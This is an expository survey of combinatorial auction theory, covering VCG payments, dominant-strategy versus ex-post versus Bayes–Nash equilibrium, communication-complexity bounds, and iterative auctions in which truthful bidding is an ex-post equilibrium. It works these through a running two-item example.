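# When truthful bidding is an equilibrium in combinatorial auctions that are not strategyproof

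## Combinatorial auctions and what it means for truthful bidding to be an equilibrium

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles of items as well as on single items. This is useful when the value of one item depends on which others the bidder wins. A mobile operator may have little use for a radio licence in one region without the licence next door, and an airline has little use for a take-off slot without a landing slot at its destination. Governments have used combinatorial auctions mainly to sell radio spectrum. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, count ten countries that used one format, the combinatorial clock auction, to sell about 20 billion dollars of spectrum between 2012 and 2014. Buyers also use combinatorial auctions, and Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, mention school milk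 in Chile and bus routes in London as examples.

The auctioneer usually wants the items to go to whoever values them most, but only the bidders know those values. A bidder who suspects that a high bid will lead to a high price has a reason to bid below their true value. The VCG payment rule removes that reason whatever the other bidders do, but auctioneers almost never use it in full. Designers of alternative rules mostly rely on a weaker claim, that truthful bidding is best for each bidder if everyone else bids truthfully too. Whether that claim holds depends on the details of each auction's rules, and how useful it is to a bidder depends on how "equilibrium" is defined.

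### Bundles, values and the efficient allocation

A bundle is any set of the items on sale, and a valuation lists a bidder's true value for each bundle. With $m$ items there are $2^m$ bundles, counting the empty one, so Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, which had 98 items, had roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$ bundles.

Bidder $i$ places value $v_i(S)$ on bundle $S$. If the bidder gets $S$ and pays $p$, its profit is $v_i(S) - p$. *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes 2006) notes that this standard model assumes bidders have no budget limits, do not care what their competitors win, and would not revise their own values on hearing someone else's. The model also excludes bidders who care what others pay, such as a telecoms company that would be glad to see a rival overpay.

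We use a small example throughout. Two items are for sale. Local bidder A wants only item 1 and values it at 7. Local bidder B wants only item 2 and values it at 6. Global bidder G values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 0. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2020) calls this the local-local-global setting and describes it as one of the smallest in which bids on different bundles interact.

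The two items are complements for G because together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values, which is zero. Bidders like G cause many of the problems in combinatorial auctions. Items are substitutes when they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, as for a bidder who would take either one but needs only one. Theorists use a more precise test, which Parkes states in terms of prices. Goods are substitutes for a bidder if, when some prices rise, the bidder still wants the items it wanted before whose prices have not changed. G fails this test. At a price of 3 per item, G wants both, for a profit of 2. If the price of item 1 rises to 6, the pair costs 9 and G no longer wants item 2 either, even though its price has not changed.

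Once the bids are in, the auctioneer has to decide who gets what. This is the winner determination problem: among all allocations $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ that give no item to two bidders, find one that maximises total reported value,

$$\max_x \sum_i \hat v_i(x_i),$$

where the hat marks a report, which may or may not be true. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody has a method that is fast on every large case. Here it takes a glance. Giving item 1 to A and item 2 to B yields 7 + 6 = 13, and giving the pair to G yields 8.

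An allocation's efficiency is its total true value divided by the highest total possible. The split between A and B is fully efficient. Giving the pair to G would yield an efficiency of 8/13, or about 62%.

### VCG payments, and why a lie cannot help

The letters VCG stand for William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. In a VCG auction each bidder submits a full valuation once, under seal. The auctioneer finds the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the loss in reported value that its presence causes the others:

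$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x_j) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x^*_j).$$

The first term is the highest total value the other bidders could get in bidder $i$'s marginal economy, which is the same allocation problem without bidder $i$. The second is the total value they get in the main economy, which includes every bidder.

Take A. Without A, the best allocation gives G the pair, worth 8. With A in the auction, B gets item 2, worth 6, and G gets nothing. A therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2. Without B, the best allocation again gives G the pair, worth 8, while in the chosen allocation the bidders other than B get 7. B pays 8 − 7 = 1. Each local bidder makes a profit of 5. (The seller collects 3 for two items that G would have bought for 8, which puts the outcome outside the core and goes a long way to explain why sellers dislike the rule.)

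A cannot gain by misreporting when the reports of B and G are held fixed. The formula sets a price for every bundle A might receive. Item 1 costs A 2, as just computed. Item 2 would cost 8, because neither B nor G could use item 1 alone, and the pair would also cost 8. A's report doesn't affect these prices and only determines which bundle A receives. A's true profit would be 5 from item 1, −8 from item 2, −1 from the pair and 0 from nothing. Truthful reporting gets A item 1, the most profitable of these options. Reporting 4 instead of 7 would change nothing, since 4 + 6 still exceeds 8 and the price stays at 2. If A reported 1, it would lose the item and the profit of 5.

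The general argument, which Ausubel and Milgrom set out as a theorem, has the same shape. Substitute the payment into bidder $i$'s profit when the auctioneer chooses allocation $x$:

$$v_i(x_i) - p_i = \Big[\, v_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(x_j) \Big] - \max_{y} \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(y_j).$$

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so bidder $i$ cannot change it and wants the auctioneer to pick the $x$ that maximises the bracket. The auctioneer picks the $x$ that maximises the same bracket with $\hat v_i$ in place of $v_i$. If bidder $i$ reports $\hat v_i = v_i$, the auctioneer therefore maximises exactly what the bidder wants maximised, and no other report can do better. This holds even if the others' reports are false.

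VCG is also close to the only rule with this property. Ausubel and Milgrom cite 1979 theorems by Green and Laffont and by Holmström, which show that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only auction in which bidders submit sealed, complete valuations, truthful bidding is always a best choice, the outcome is efficient and losers pay nothing. A designer who wants different payments from the winners has to give up at least one of these other features.

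### Three standards of equilibrium

To compare VCG with auctions that run over several rounds, we generalize bids to strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what a bidder will answer at every point in the auction, given its valuation and what it has seen so far. Let $s_i(v_i)$ be the truthful strategy of bidder $i$ with valuation $v_i$, $b_i$ any other strategy, $b_{-i}$ a set of strategies for the rivals, and $u_i$ bidder $i$'s profit.

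An auction is strategyproof if truth is a best choice whatever the rivals do. In symbols,

$$u_i(s_i(v_i),\, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(b_i,\, b_{-i})$$

for every $v_i$, every $b_i$ and every $b_{-i}$. Economists say that truth is then a dominant strategy. A bidder in such an auction needs to know nothing about its rivals: their values do not matter, and neither does their competence or their sanity. Ausubel and Milgrom count this as a saving of real money, because bidders have no reason to research each other, and they regard such research as pure waste from society's point of view.

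Truthful bidding is an ex-post Nash equilibrium under a narrower condition,

$$u_i(s_i(v_i),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(b_i,\, s_{-i}(v_{-i})),$$

for every $v_i$, every $b_i$ and every set of rival valuations $v_{-i}$. The rivals may have any values at all, but they have to bid truthfully on them. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, who credit the concept to Crémer and McLean (1985), put it in terms of regret: when the auction is over and all the values are known, no truthful bidder wishes it had bid otherwise, given that the others were truthful too. A bidder still needs no information about its rivals' values. It does need some confidence in how they bid.

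A Bayes–Nash equilibrium only has to be right on average. Each bidder starts with beliefs about the others' values, in the form of a probability distribution that all of them share, and the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(v_i),\, s_{-i}(v_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(b_i,\, s_{-i}(v_{-i}))\big],$$

with the average taken over $v_{-i}$. Here $s$ can be any set of strategies and is often an untruthful one. For A this is much more demanding. A would need the right odds on B's and G's values, and also a correct idea of how B and G turn values into bids.

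The lecture notes *SAAs (Before the EPIC Auction Design Recipe)* (2025), from a Brown University computer science course, illustrate the wide gap between the last two standards with a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If $n$ bidders have values drawn uniformly from the same range starting at zero, it is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium for each to bid a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of its value. With two bidders and values between 0 and 100, a bidder with a value of 80 bids 40. This bid is best on average, but after seeing the rival's bid, the bidder would almost always wish it had bid differently. If the rival's value is 20, the rival bids 10, and the bidder wins but wishes it had bid 11. If the rival's value is 90, the rival bids 45 and wins, and the bidder wishes it had bid 46.

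If an auction is strategyproof, truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium, which in turn is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium whatever the bidders believe. For this reason, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001), in *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, suggest calling ex-post solutions "probability-independent".

### Why several rounds destroy strategyproofness

In a sealed auction where all bidders report their full valuations at once, truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium exactly when the auction is strategyproof. The Brown University notes explain that any report a rival submits, true or false, is the truthful report of some possible valuation. So if truthful bidding is a best response to truthful rivals whatever their valuations, it is a best response to anything they could submit.

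That reasoning fails once one bidder can react to another. For example, the auctioneer could keep the VCG payments but ask for values in public, one bidder at a time, starting with A. B is truthful, and G plans to bid 20 for the pair if A's answer exceeds 6, and 8 otherwise.

If A truthfully answers 7, G bids 20. The local bids total only 13, so G wins both items and A gets nothing. If A answers 5 instead, G bids 8. The local bids now total 11, so A wins item 1, pays 8 − 6 = 2 as before, and makes a profit of 5.

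The problem comes from the public bidding, not the payment rule. Truthful bidding is A's best reply to a fixed bid of 20 from G, since item 1 would then cost 14, and also to a fixed bid of 8. The proof for the sealed auction took the others' reports as fixed, but in the public auction A's answer determines which of the two bids A will face. The same problem can arise with a single item. Dobzinski and colleagues describe a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, with bids announced in turn. The later bidders plan to bid 0 unless the first bidder bids exactly 10, in which case one of them will bid 9. A first bidder whose value is 10 therefore does better to bid 11 and pay 0 than to bid truthfully and pay 9.

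G's plan is foolish, because when A tells the truth, G pays the 13 that A and B lose, for a pair worth 8 to it. Bidding 8 would have cost G nothing. Strategyproofness still requires truth to be a best reply to this plan, as to every other. Ex-post equilibrium does not, because a truthful G could not follow the plan. No valuation makes the pair worth 20 after one answer from A and 8 after another. *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (2017) gives this as the general reason why truth is an ex-post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy in multi-round auctions that arrive at the VCG outcome. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) says that truth is, very roughly, a dominant strategy so long as the others do not play "crazy" strategies. Another set of notes from Brown University defines an intermediate standard, dominance "up to consistency", which requires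 truth to be a best reply to rivals who may lie but must bid consistently. If bidding consistently means keeping to one valuation throughout, even a false one, this standard also excludes G's plan.

*Ascending Auctions* (Goldner, 2022) gives an example in which a rival would gain from such a threat if the other side believed it. Two items sell in parallel, each in its own auction with a rising price. Bidder 1 values them at 3 and 2, bidder 2 values them at 2 and 1, and each values the pair at the sum. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins both items, at prices of 2 and 1, and makes a profit of 2. Now suppose bidder 2 threatens to keep bidding on both items, up to a price of 3, if bidder 1 bids on the first item at the outset. An honest bidder 1 triggers the threat and ends up with nothing. If it left the first item alone, it would win the second at a price of 1 and make a profit of 1. Bidder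 2 would then get the first item almost free, so it has a motive that G lacked, although it would still lose money by carrying out the threat. Rivals may also react to early bids without having made a threat. The first Brown University notes point out that early bids can excite other bidders and lead them to bid far more than they meant to pay.

An auctioneer can make such plans less effective by hiding the bids, since G cannot react to an answer it does not see. Hiding everything is hard when later prices and questions depend on earlier answers. Ausubel, in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, distinguishes auctions that reveal every bid after each round, auctions that reveal only total demand, and auctions that reveal only whether bidding is still open, and warns that the choice can affect the outcome. Ausubel also strengthens the equilibrium concept for auctions with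 several rounds. Under the plain definition, strategies need only be mutual best replies from the start of the auction, which puts little restriction on what a bidder does after something unexpected. An ex post perfect equilibrium requires them to remain mutual best replies from every point onward, after any history of bids and for any set of values. If truthful bidding is such an equilibrium, a bidder who has just seen a rival bid unexpectedly still has reason to bid truthfully, provided it expects everyone to do so from then on.

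Designers accept ex-post equilibrium, a weaker standard than dominant strategies, because dominant strategies can require far more communication. Dobzinski and colleagues compared how much information bidders have to send under each standard when everyone can see all messages. For bidders whose valuations satisfy the substitutes condition, an auction can find the efficient allocation and the VCG payments, with truth as an ex-post equilibrium, using communication that grows only polynomially with the number of items. Any auction that achieves full efficiency in dominant strategies needs an exponential amount, even with two bidders, although substitutes had been considered the easy case. Parkes defends the ex-post standard on the ground that it requires no knowledge of rivals' valuations, which companies in a spectrum auction guard closely. A bidder does still have to trust that rivals will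 bid truthfully.

### Worse equilibria and idle ties

Even where truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium, it may not be the only one. Holzman and colleagues found a family of others in the sealed VCG auction. Suppose A, B and G all bid only on the pair, with A offering 7, B offering 6 and G offering 8. G wins and pays 7. A cannot gain by returning to an honest bid on item 1, because there is no bid on item 2 alone to combine it with, and outbidding G for the pair would mean paying 8 for something A values at 7. Nor can B, for the same reasons. The argument holds for any values the three might have, so bidding only on the pair is an ex-post equilibrium. In this instance its efficiency is 62%, and the seller earns 7, compared with 3 under truthful bidding.

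Holzman and colleagues call this a bundling equilibrium and show which restricted sets of bundles support one. The set must contain the complement of each of its bundles and the union of any two that do not overlap. In *Characterization of ex post equilibrium in the VCG combinatorial auctions*, Holzman and Monderer (2004) then proved that with three or more potential buyers there are no other ex-post equilibria. With two items, this leaves exactly two equilibria, one in which bidders bid truthfully on everything and one in which they bid only on the pair. The number of equilibria grows with the number of items, and the inefficient ones appeal to bidders because they require valuing far fewer bundles.

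In the sealed auction, there is a good argument for expecting the truthful equilibrium, because bidding truthfully is a best reply even if the other bidders do not bid truthfully. That argument no longer holds when the auction runs over several rounds, so proving that truthful bidding is one ex-post equilibrium does not show that bidders will play it.

A second weakness is that the definitions use $\ge$, so a best reply only has to be as good as the alternatives, not better. When B and G bid truthfully, A makes a profit of 5 whether it reports 7, 3 or 300 for item 1. When the local bidders are truthful, G loses and pays nothing with any bid below 13, so its truthful bid of 8 is as good for it as 0 or 12. But if G bids 12 instead of 8, A pays 6 instead of 2, and B pays 5 instead of 1. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium strategy for G, but G has no positive reason to follow it, which becomes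 a serious problem under the rules of the combinatorial clock auction.

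## Why the full VCG auction is rarely run

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the sealed VCG auction, but it requires bidders to write down their valuations. Nobody could do that for the $3 \times 10^{29}$ bundles in Canada's 2014 auction. According to Brero and colleagues, the final round of a combinatorial clock auction accepts at most 500 bids from each bidder.

Most bundles have no chance of appearing in the best allocation. A well-chosen series of questions can let an auctioneer skip them in some cases, but no series works in all cases.

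### How much bidders have to communicate

In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) allowed bidders to have any valuations in which extra items never make a bundle worth less. They proved that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation of $m$ items must, in the worst case, transmit at least $2^m - 1$ numbers, as many as one bidder's complete valuation contains. This bound holds for any number of rounds and any kind of question. It does not depend on incentives, because the proof assumes that every bidder answers honestly.

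An auctioneer may need precise values for every bundle to tell which divisions of the items are efficient, even with only two bidders and two items. Suppose bidder 1 values item 1 at 4, item 2 at 3 and the pair at 9. Suppose bidder 2 values each bundle at 9 minus bidder 1's value for the remaining items, which makes 6 for item 1, 5 for item 2 and 9 for the pair. Every division then yields a total value of exactly 9. If bidder 1's value for item 1 were 4.5 and bidder 2's values stayed the same, giving item 1 to bidder 1 and item 2 to bidder 2 would be the only efficient division. If it were 3.5, that division would be the only inefficient one.

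In general, write $M$ for the set of all items and give bidder 2 the "dual" valuation $\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S)$. Suppose the bidders $(v, \tilde v)$ and the bidders $(w, \tilde w)$ sent exactly the same messages. Each bidder answers from its own valuation and what it has heard so far, so the mixed pairs $(v, \tilde w)$ and $(w, \tilde v)$ would send those messages too, and all four pairs would end up with the same allocation. Say it gives bundle $T$ to bidder 1. For the pair $(v, \tilde w)$, giving bidder 1 a bundle $S$ yields

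$$v(S) + w(M) - w(S),$$

so $T$ must maximise $v(S) - w(S)$. For the pair $(w, \tilde v)$, the same $T$ must maximise $w(S) - v(S)$. The difference between $v$ and $w$ is therefore the same for every bundle, and since both are zero for the empty bundle, $v = w$. Every possible valuation needs its own sequence of messages, so the messages carry as much information as the valuation itself.

In their own proof, Nisan and Segal show that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, meaning that each bidder likes its own bundle best at those prices and the seller could not earn more from another allocation. The prices may have to differ between bidders, and a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices.

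Accepting less than full efficiency does little to reduce how much bidders must communicate. With two bidders, selling all the items as one lot to the highest bidder guarantees at least half the maximum value. To guarantee any more than half, the bidders must send at least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits for $m$ items. With 40 items that is about 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing. With Canada's 98 licences, the formula gives roughly $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ bits.

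These are worst-case results, and the worst case may be rare. Nisan and Segal found probability distributions for which beating the single lot *on average* also takes exponential communication, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic. Restricting the valuations can make the problem much easier. If goods are substitutes for every bidder, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation, which can be found with polynomial communication. If bidders merely have diminishing returns, so that an item adds less value the more they already hold, exact efficiency again takes exponential communication, although a simple item-by-item procedure secures at least half the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal conclude that anyone proposing an auction design should have to say for which valuations it works well.

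They also consider communication a bigger obstacle in practice than computation. When they wrote, software could already solve the winner determination problem exactly for auctions with hundreds of items and thousands of bids, but software cannot supply values that bidders have not worked out.

### Why VCG payments need the best allocation

Nisan and Ronen (2011) showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that an auction is almost never strategyproof if it makes the obvious compromise of collecting a manageable number of bids, finding a good allocation with a fast method, and applying the VCG formula to the result.

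In the example with A, B and G, A values item 1 at 7, B values item 2 at 6, and G values the pair at 8. A greedy rule accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that doesn't conflict with those already accepted, and so on. If everyone bids truthfully, the rule accepts G's bid first, which blocks the other two. The resulting value is 8 out of a possible 13, an efficiency of 62%.

If A instead bids 9 for item 1, the rule accepts A's bid first, rejects G's and then accepts B's. Without A, the rule would have given G the pair, worth 8. The others get 6 in the chosen allocation, so A pays the difference of 2. A's profit rises from 0 to 5. B and G were both truthful, so truthful bidding here is not an ex-post equilibrium, and therefore not a dominant strategy either.

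A's lie also raises efficiency to 100%. Profit and efficiency rise together here because VCG payments still tie a bidder's profit to the total value of the chosen allocation, counting its own true value and the others' reported values. A bidder therefore gains from lying only when the lie leads the method to an allocation with a higher total, and it has to guess when this will happen. If B had stayed away, the same bid of 9 would have won A item 1 at a price of 8, for a loss of 1. A now needs to know about its rivals, which strategyproofness was supposed to make unnecessary. If several bidders lie to improve the allocation and each guesses wrong, the result can be worse than if all had told the truth.

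Nisan and Ronen's theorem covers almost every fast method. Leaving aside exact ties between allocations, VCG payments preserve strategyproofness only if the method always finds the best allocation within some fixed set. Selling everything as one lot meets this condition, because the method picks the best of the allocations that give one bidder everything. But if A and B were the only bidders, A would win the lot, including item 2, which only B wants. Nisan and Ronen prove that any strategyproof auction with VCG payments that is not fully efficient must, for some valuations, deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. Ordinary greedy and local-search methods don't do this, so they don't meet the condition.

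The theorem deals with limits on computation, but Nisan and Ronen note that limits on communication have similar implications. For example, suppose a bidder wants either of two items, valuing item 1 at 7 and item 2 at 6, but may submit only one bid. A rival bids 6 for item 1, and nobody else bids for item 2. An honest bid of 7 for item 1 earns a profit of 1, while an honest bid of 6 for item 2 earns 6. Against other rival bids, item 1 could be the better choice. Bidding truthfully on each bundle is therefore no longer a complete strategy, because the bidder must also choose which bundles to bid on.

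Nisan and Ronen's remedy, the "second chance" mechanism, lets bidders help the auctioneer openly. Each bidder submits a valuation and an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and suggests different inputs for the allocation method. The auctioneer runs the method on the original reports and on each set of suggested inputs, picks the resulting allocation worth most according to the original reports, and computes VCG-style payments from it. In the example, A reports its true value of 7 and adds the appeal "try again as if I had bid 9". The first run gives G the pair, worth 8. The second splits the items between A and B, worth 13 at their reported values, so the auctioneer chooses the split and A pays 2. If B had stayed away, the second run would have yielded only 7, so the auctioneer would have kept the first allocation and A would have avoided its loss.

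If all bidders are truthful, the outcome is at least as good as the allocation method would have found on its own, but the case for being truthful is weaker than in VCG. Nisan and Ronen show that a bidder who knows ways to exploit the allocation method, but not its rivals' appeals, can always put that knowledge into an appeal submitted with a truthful report, provided the auctioneer allows enough computing time. The bidder then knows of no situation in which lying would do better. A bidder who could predict its rivals' appeals might still gain by lying. Push bids in machine-learning auctions use a similar idea, but bidders submit bundles and values instead of programs.

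### Faults that remain when bidders report everything

Even with few enough items for complete reports and exact computation, sellers have reasons to avoid VCG. Ausubel and Milgrom measure its revenue against the core. Let $w(S)$ be the highest total value that a group $S$ can create by trading among themselves, which is zero if the group does not include the seller. If $L$ is the set of all participants and $\pi_i$ is participant $i$'s profit (for the seller, its revenue), the outcome is in the core when

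$$\sum_{i \in L} \pi_i = w(L) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i \ge w(S) \ \text{ for every group } S.$$

If the second condition fails for some group, its members could all do better by leaving the auction and dealing with each other. Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a standard of competitive pricing because, if brokers competed to hire groups of participants, the resulting profits would be exactly those in the core.

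When A, B and G bid truthfully, the seller collects 3 and G gets nothing, but the two could create 8 by trading with each other. If G bought the pair for 5, both G and the seller would be better off. The outcome would be in the core only if A and B paid at least 8 between them.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that a bidder's VCG profit is the highest it could get in any core outcome. A could make 5 in the core if it paid 2 and B paid 6, and B could make 5 if it paid 1 and A paid 7. Under VCG, A pays 2 and B pays 1, so both make 5 at the seller's expense. Whenever a VCG outcome lies outside the core, the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

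Adding a bidder or raising a bidder's value can even reduce revenue. Without B, G would win the pair and pay 7. When B joins, revenue drops to 3, and if B's value then rose from 6 to 8, revenue would drop to 1. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, two bidders each value one licence at 2 billion dollars, a third values the pair at 2 billion, and the seller receives nothing. They call this weakness decisive against VCG for most practical purposes. Core-selecting payments address the low revenue but weaken the incentive to bid truthfully.

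The same feature lets losing bidders win by overbidding together. Suppose A values item 1 at 3 and B values item 2 at 2. If everyone bids truthfully, G wins, as it should, and pays 5. If A and B each bid 8 instead, they win and pay nothing. A's payment is the value of the best allocation without A, which is 8, minus B's reported value, which is also 8. B's payment is zero for the same reason. A and B make profits of 3 and 2, the seller's revenue falls from 5 to 0, and efficiency falls to 5/8.

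This doesn't contradict strategyproofness, which only rules out gains from a bidder acting alone. If A bid 8 while B stayed truthful, A would win but pay 6 for an item it values at 3. Once both have agreed to bid 8, neither can gain by breaking the agreement, but it is weak because neither would lose by breaking it. If A returned to its truthful bid of 3, A would still win for free, while B would have to pay 5.

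A single bidder can do the same with a false second identity. Suppose one company values each item at 2 and the pair at 4. Under its own name, it would have to pay 8 for the pair to beat G, a loss of 4. If it registers under two names and bids 8 for a different item under each, it wins both and pays nothing, because VCG charges each name only for the harm it does to other bidders and treats the company's other name as one of them. When bidders can choose how many names to use, bidding truthfully under one name is no longer always best.

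All of these examples depend on G wanting the two items only as a pair. If G would instead pay 4 for either item and 8 for both, A and B would pay 4 each in the original example, the seller would collect 8, and the outcome would be in the core. In the other two examples, the pretended values of 8 would no longer reduce the prices to zero. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that none of these faults can occur if goods are substitutes for every bidder. But if goods are not substitutes for even one bidder, there are simple values for the other bidders that produce all of these faults. Spectrum auctioneers allow package bids largely because they expect some bidders not to view the goods as substitutes.

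VCG also distorts decisions made before the auction. If A and B (with their original values of 7 and 6) merged, the new company would pay 8 for the pair, instead of the total of 3 they pay when bidding separately. The merger would have to create more than 5 in extra value to be profitable.

Budgets can remove the dominant strategy. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a bidder who has 1.2 billion dollars to spend and values one licence at 1 billion and two at 2 billion. One rival bids 800 million for a single licence. A second rival bids either nothing or 1.1 billion for one, and the bidder doesn't know which. In both cases the bidder's ideal VCG purchase costs 800 million, which it can afford. But it can't bid more than 1.2 billion for the pair, so if the second rival bids nothing, the bidder must bid less than 400 million for a single licence to win both. If the second rival bids 1.1 billion, the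 bidder must bid more than 800 million for a single licence to win one.

Other objections are more political. Two bidders who each bid 12 for one of two identical items can pay different prices, such as 8 and 1, because their bids for the pair differ. The public may also resent a company that pays far less for a government asset than it said the asset was worth, and companies may fear that others will later use their reported values against them. Ausubel and Milgrom give privacy less weight than the other faults, because encryption can hide the bids and people routinely enter their maximum bids on sites like eBay.

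### What truthfulness itself costs

To get truthful answers from self-interested bidders, an auctioneer has to learn enough to compute the right payments as well as the allocation. In *The Communication Cost of Selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2005) measured the extra communication this takes and found that it can be large even with one item and two bidders.

Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and each bidder's value is a random number between 0 and 1, written in binary. In each round both bidders report their next digit, and the first time the digits differ, the item goes to whoever reported 1. Each round has an even chance of deciding the winner, so honest bidders need at most four bits on average, however many digits their values have. To make honesty an equilibrium, the auctioneer must also set a price very close to the rival's value, since otherwise a bidder whose value is only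 just above or below the rival's would gain by misreporting. Setting that price requires almost all the rival's digits, so the average communication grows without limit as values become more precise.

The extra communication needed to make truthful bidding an equilibrium has an upper bound when measured in the worst case rather than on average. If honest bidders can settle on an outcome with $c$ bits, and some payments would make truth-telling worthwhile, then $2^c - 1$ bits are enough to make truth-telling an ex-post equilibrium. The auctioneer can have every bidder write down in advance what it would answer at every point in the original procedure. Fadel and Segal (2009) showed in the journal version that the communication needed can come close to this bound for Bayes–Nash equilibrium, but left the ex-post case open.

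*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) shows that making truthful reporting an equilibrium can require exponentially more communication than choosing the outcome alone. In its example, Bob holds a string of $n$ binary digits. Alice reports which digit matters to her, and Bob's answer decides between two neighbouring outcomes. This takes only about $\log n$ bits. But to keep Alice honest, the payments must differ between neighbouring outcomes by an amount that depends on the digit. These differences add up from one outcome to the next, so the payments encode Bob's whole string, and any version with truth as an ex-post equilibrium needs about $n$ bits.

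Making an efficient auction truthful usually takes less extra communication than in this contrived example. Nisan and Segal point out that an auctioneer who has found the efficient allocation can ask each bidder what its bundle is worth and pay it the sum of the others' answers. Every bidder then wants the highest total value, so honesty throughout is an ex-post equilibrium. The auctioneer can turn these subsidies into VCG payments by charging each bidder the highest total value the others could have achieved without it. With $n$ bidders, finding these fees multiplies the communication by at most $n + 1$.

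Implementing an allocation in dominant strategies can require far more communication than implementing it in ex-post equilibrium. In a second construction by Rubinstein and colleagues, two groups of $m$ items are for sale. In each group, Alice values her favourite half at 4, the other half at 1, and every other bundle of that size at nothing. For every way of halving a group, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at nothing. A short procedure allocates the items efficiently. Alice says how she would divide each group, without revealing which half she prefers, and Bob picks his halves. Truth-telling is an ex-post equilibrium without any payments.

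Answering truthfully isn't a dominant strategy for Alice. Bob could plan to leave her the wrong half of both groups if she answers truthfully, giving her a total of 2, but to leave her the favourite half of the first group if she lies about the second, giving her a total of 4. Bob would gain nothing by this plan. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that every dominant-strategy procedure for this problem needs communication exponential in $m$. To keep the exchange short, Bob must learn something about Alice before answering, which makes such plans possible. Complete sealed reports would rule them out, but Bob's would be exponentially long.

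This means designers have no general way to turn an ex-post design into a strategyproof one while keeping communication reasonable. Rubinstein and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the communication gap cannot be large in two-bidder auctions where extra items never reduce a bidder's value and valuations are otherwise unrestricted. But the gap is not confined to artificial cases, since Dobzinski and colleagues found an exponential one for bidders who treat the items as substitutes.

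Requiring truthfulness can also reduce the efficiency that an auction can guarantee with limited communication. In *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) studied two bidders with a broad class of valuations that excludes complements. If the bidders are honest, they can secure 75% of the maximum value with polynomial communication, but any truthful auction that guarantees more than about 74.6% needs exponential communication. The proven gap is tiny, but it was the first of its kind. According to *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024), it is plausible that no truthful auction without randomization does better than VCG payments combined with a restricted set of allocations. If so, the true gap would be much larger.

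Nisan and Segal's communication bound applies even when bidders are honest, so relaxing the standard to ex-post equilibrium does not avoid it. An auction can be both short and fully efficient only if the valuations have a helpful structure or happen to let the auctioneer find the best allocation early. If the auction stops before finding that allocation, bidders again have a reason to misreport, as A did under the greedy rule.

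## Iterative auctions in which truthful bidding is provably an ex-post equilibrium

Some iterative auctions query bidders until the efficient allocation and the VCG payments are known, and truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium in these auctions. The proofs differ in detail, but they all show that a bidder who deviates can do no better than a bidder who lies in a sealed-bid VCG auction.

### The general argument

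Suppose everyone except A bids truthfully, and A is considering some other way of bidding.

1. The rules only let A give answers that an honest bidder with some valuation could have given. Call that valuation $v'_A$.
2. The other bidders are truthful, so their answers depend on their own valuations and the questions they face. The auctioneer therefore hears exactly what it would hear if A's true valuation were $v'_A$ and everyone were honest.
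3. With honest bidders the auction always ends in the efficient allocation with VCG payments. A therefore gets the bundle, and pays the price, that it would have got by reporting $v'_A$ in a sealed VCG auction.
4. In a sealed VCG auction no report earns A more than the truth does, and bidding truthfully here leads to that same truthful outcome. The deviation cannot pay.

The argument holds only if truthful bidding leads to an efficient allocation and exact VCG payments, and the rules force each bidder's answers to be consistent with some valuation. If the allocation can be inefficient, A may gain by steering the auctioneer to a better one, as it did under the greedy rule. If A pays more than its VCG payment, it may be able to lower the price by understating its value. If the rules let A ask for item 1 at a price of 3, refuse it at 4 and ask for it again at 5, no valuation explains its answers,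 so there is no VCG report to compare them with.

*On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects* (de Vries, Schummer and Vohra, 2005) shows that an auction doesn't have to charge exact VCG payments for every valuation a bidder might imitate. Suppose it charges VCG payments when everyone bids truthfully, but charges bidder A more than the VCG payment when A imitates some false valuation. Imitating that valuation then earns A no more than the same lie would earn under VCG, so bidding truthfully is still best for A.

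Activity rules can enforce consistency. *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations* (Mishra and Parkes, 2004) needs only two of them for auctions in which values are whole numbers and prices rise by 1 at a time. Once a bidder has named a bundle as one of its favourites, it must keep naming that bundle in later rounds, along with every bundle that contains it. An honest bidder obeys both rules automatically. Its prices rise only on its current favourites, so other bundles can become as attractive as these but not more so.

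Such rules do not make the auction strategyproof, because they can only check the answers a bidder actually gives. If G again plans to bid up to 20 or up to 8 depending on what A does, its answers look like an honest bidder's in either case.

### Prices that clear every marginal economy

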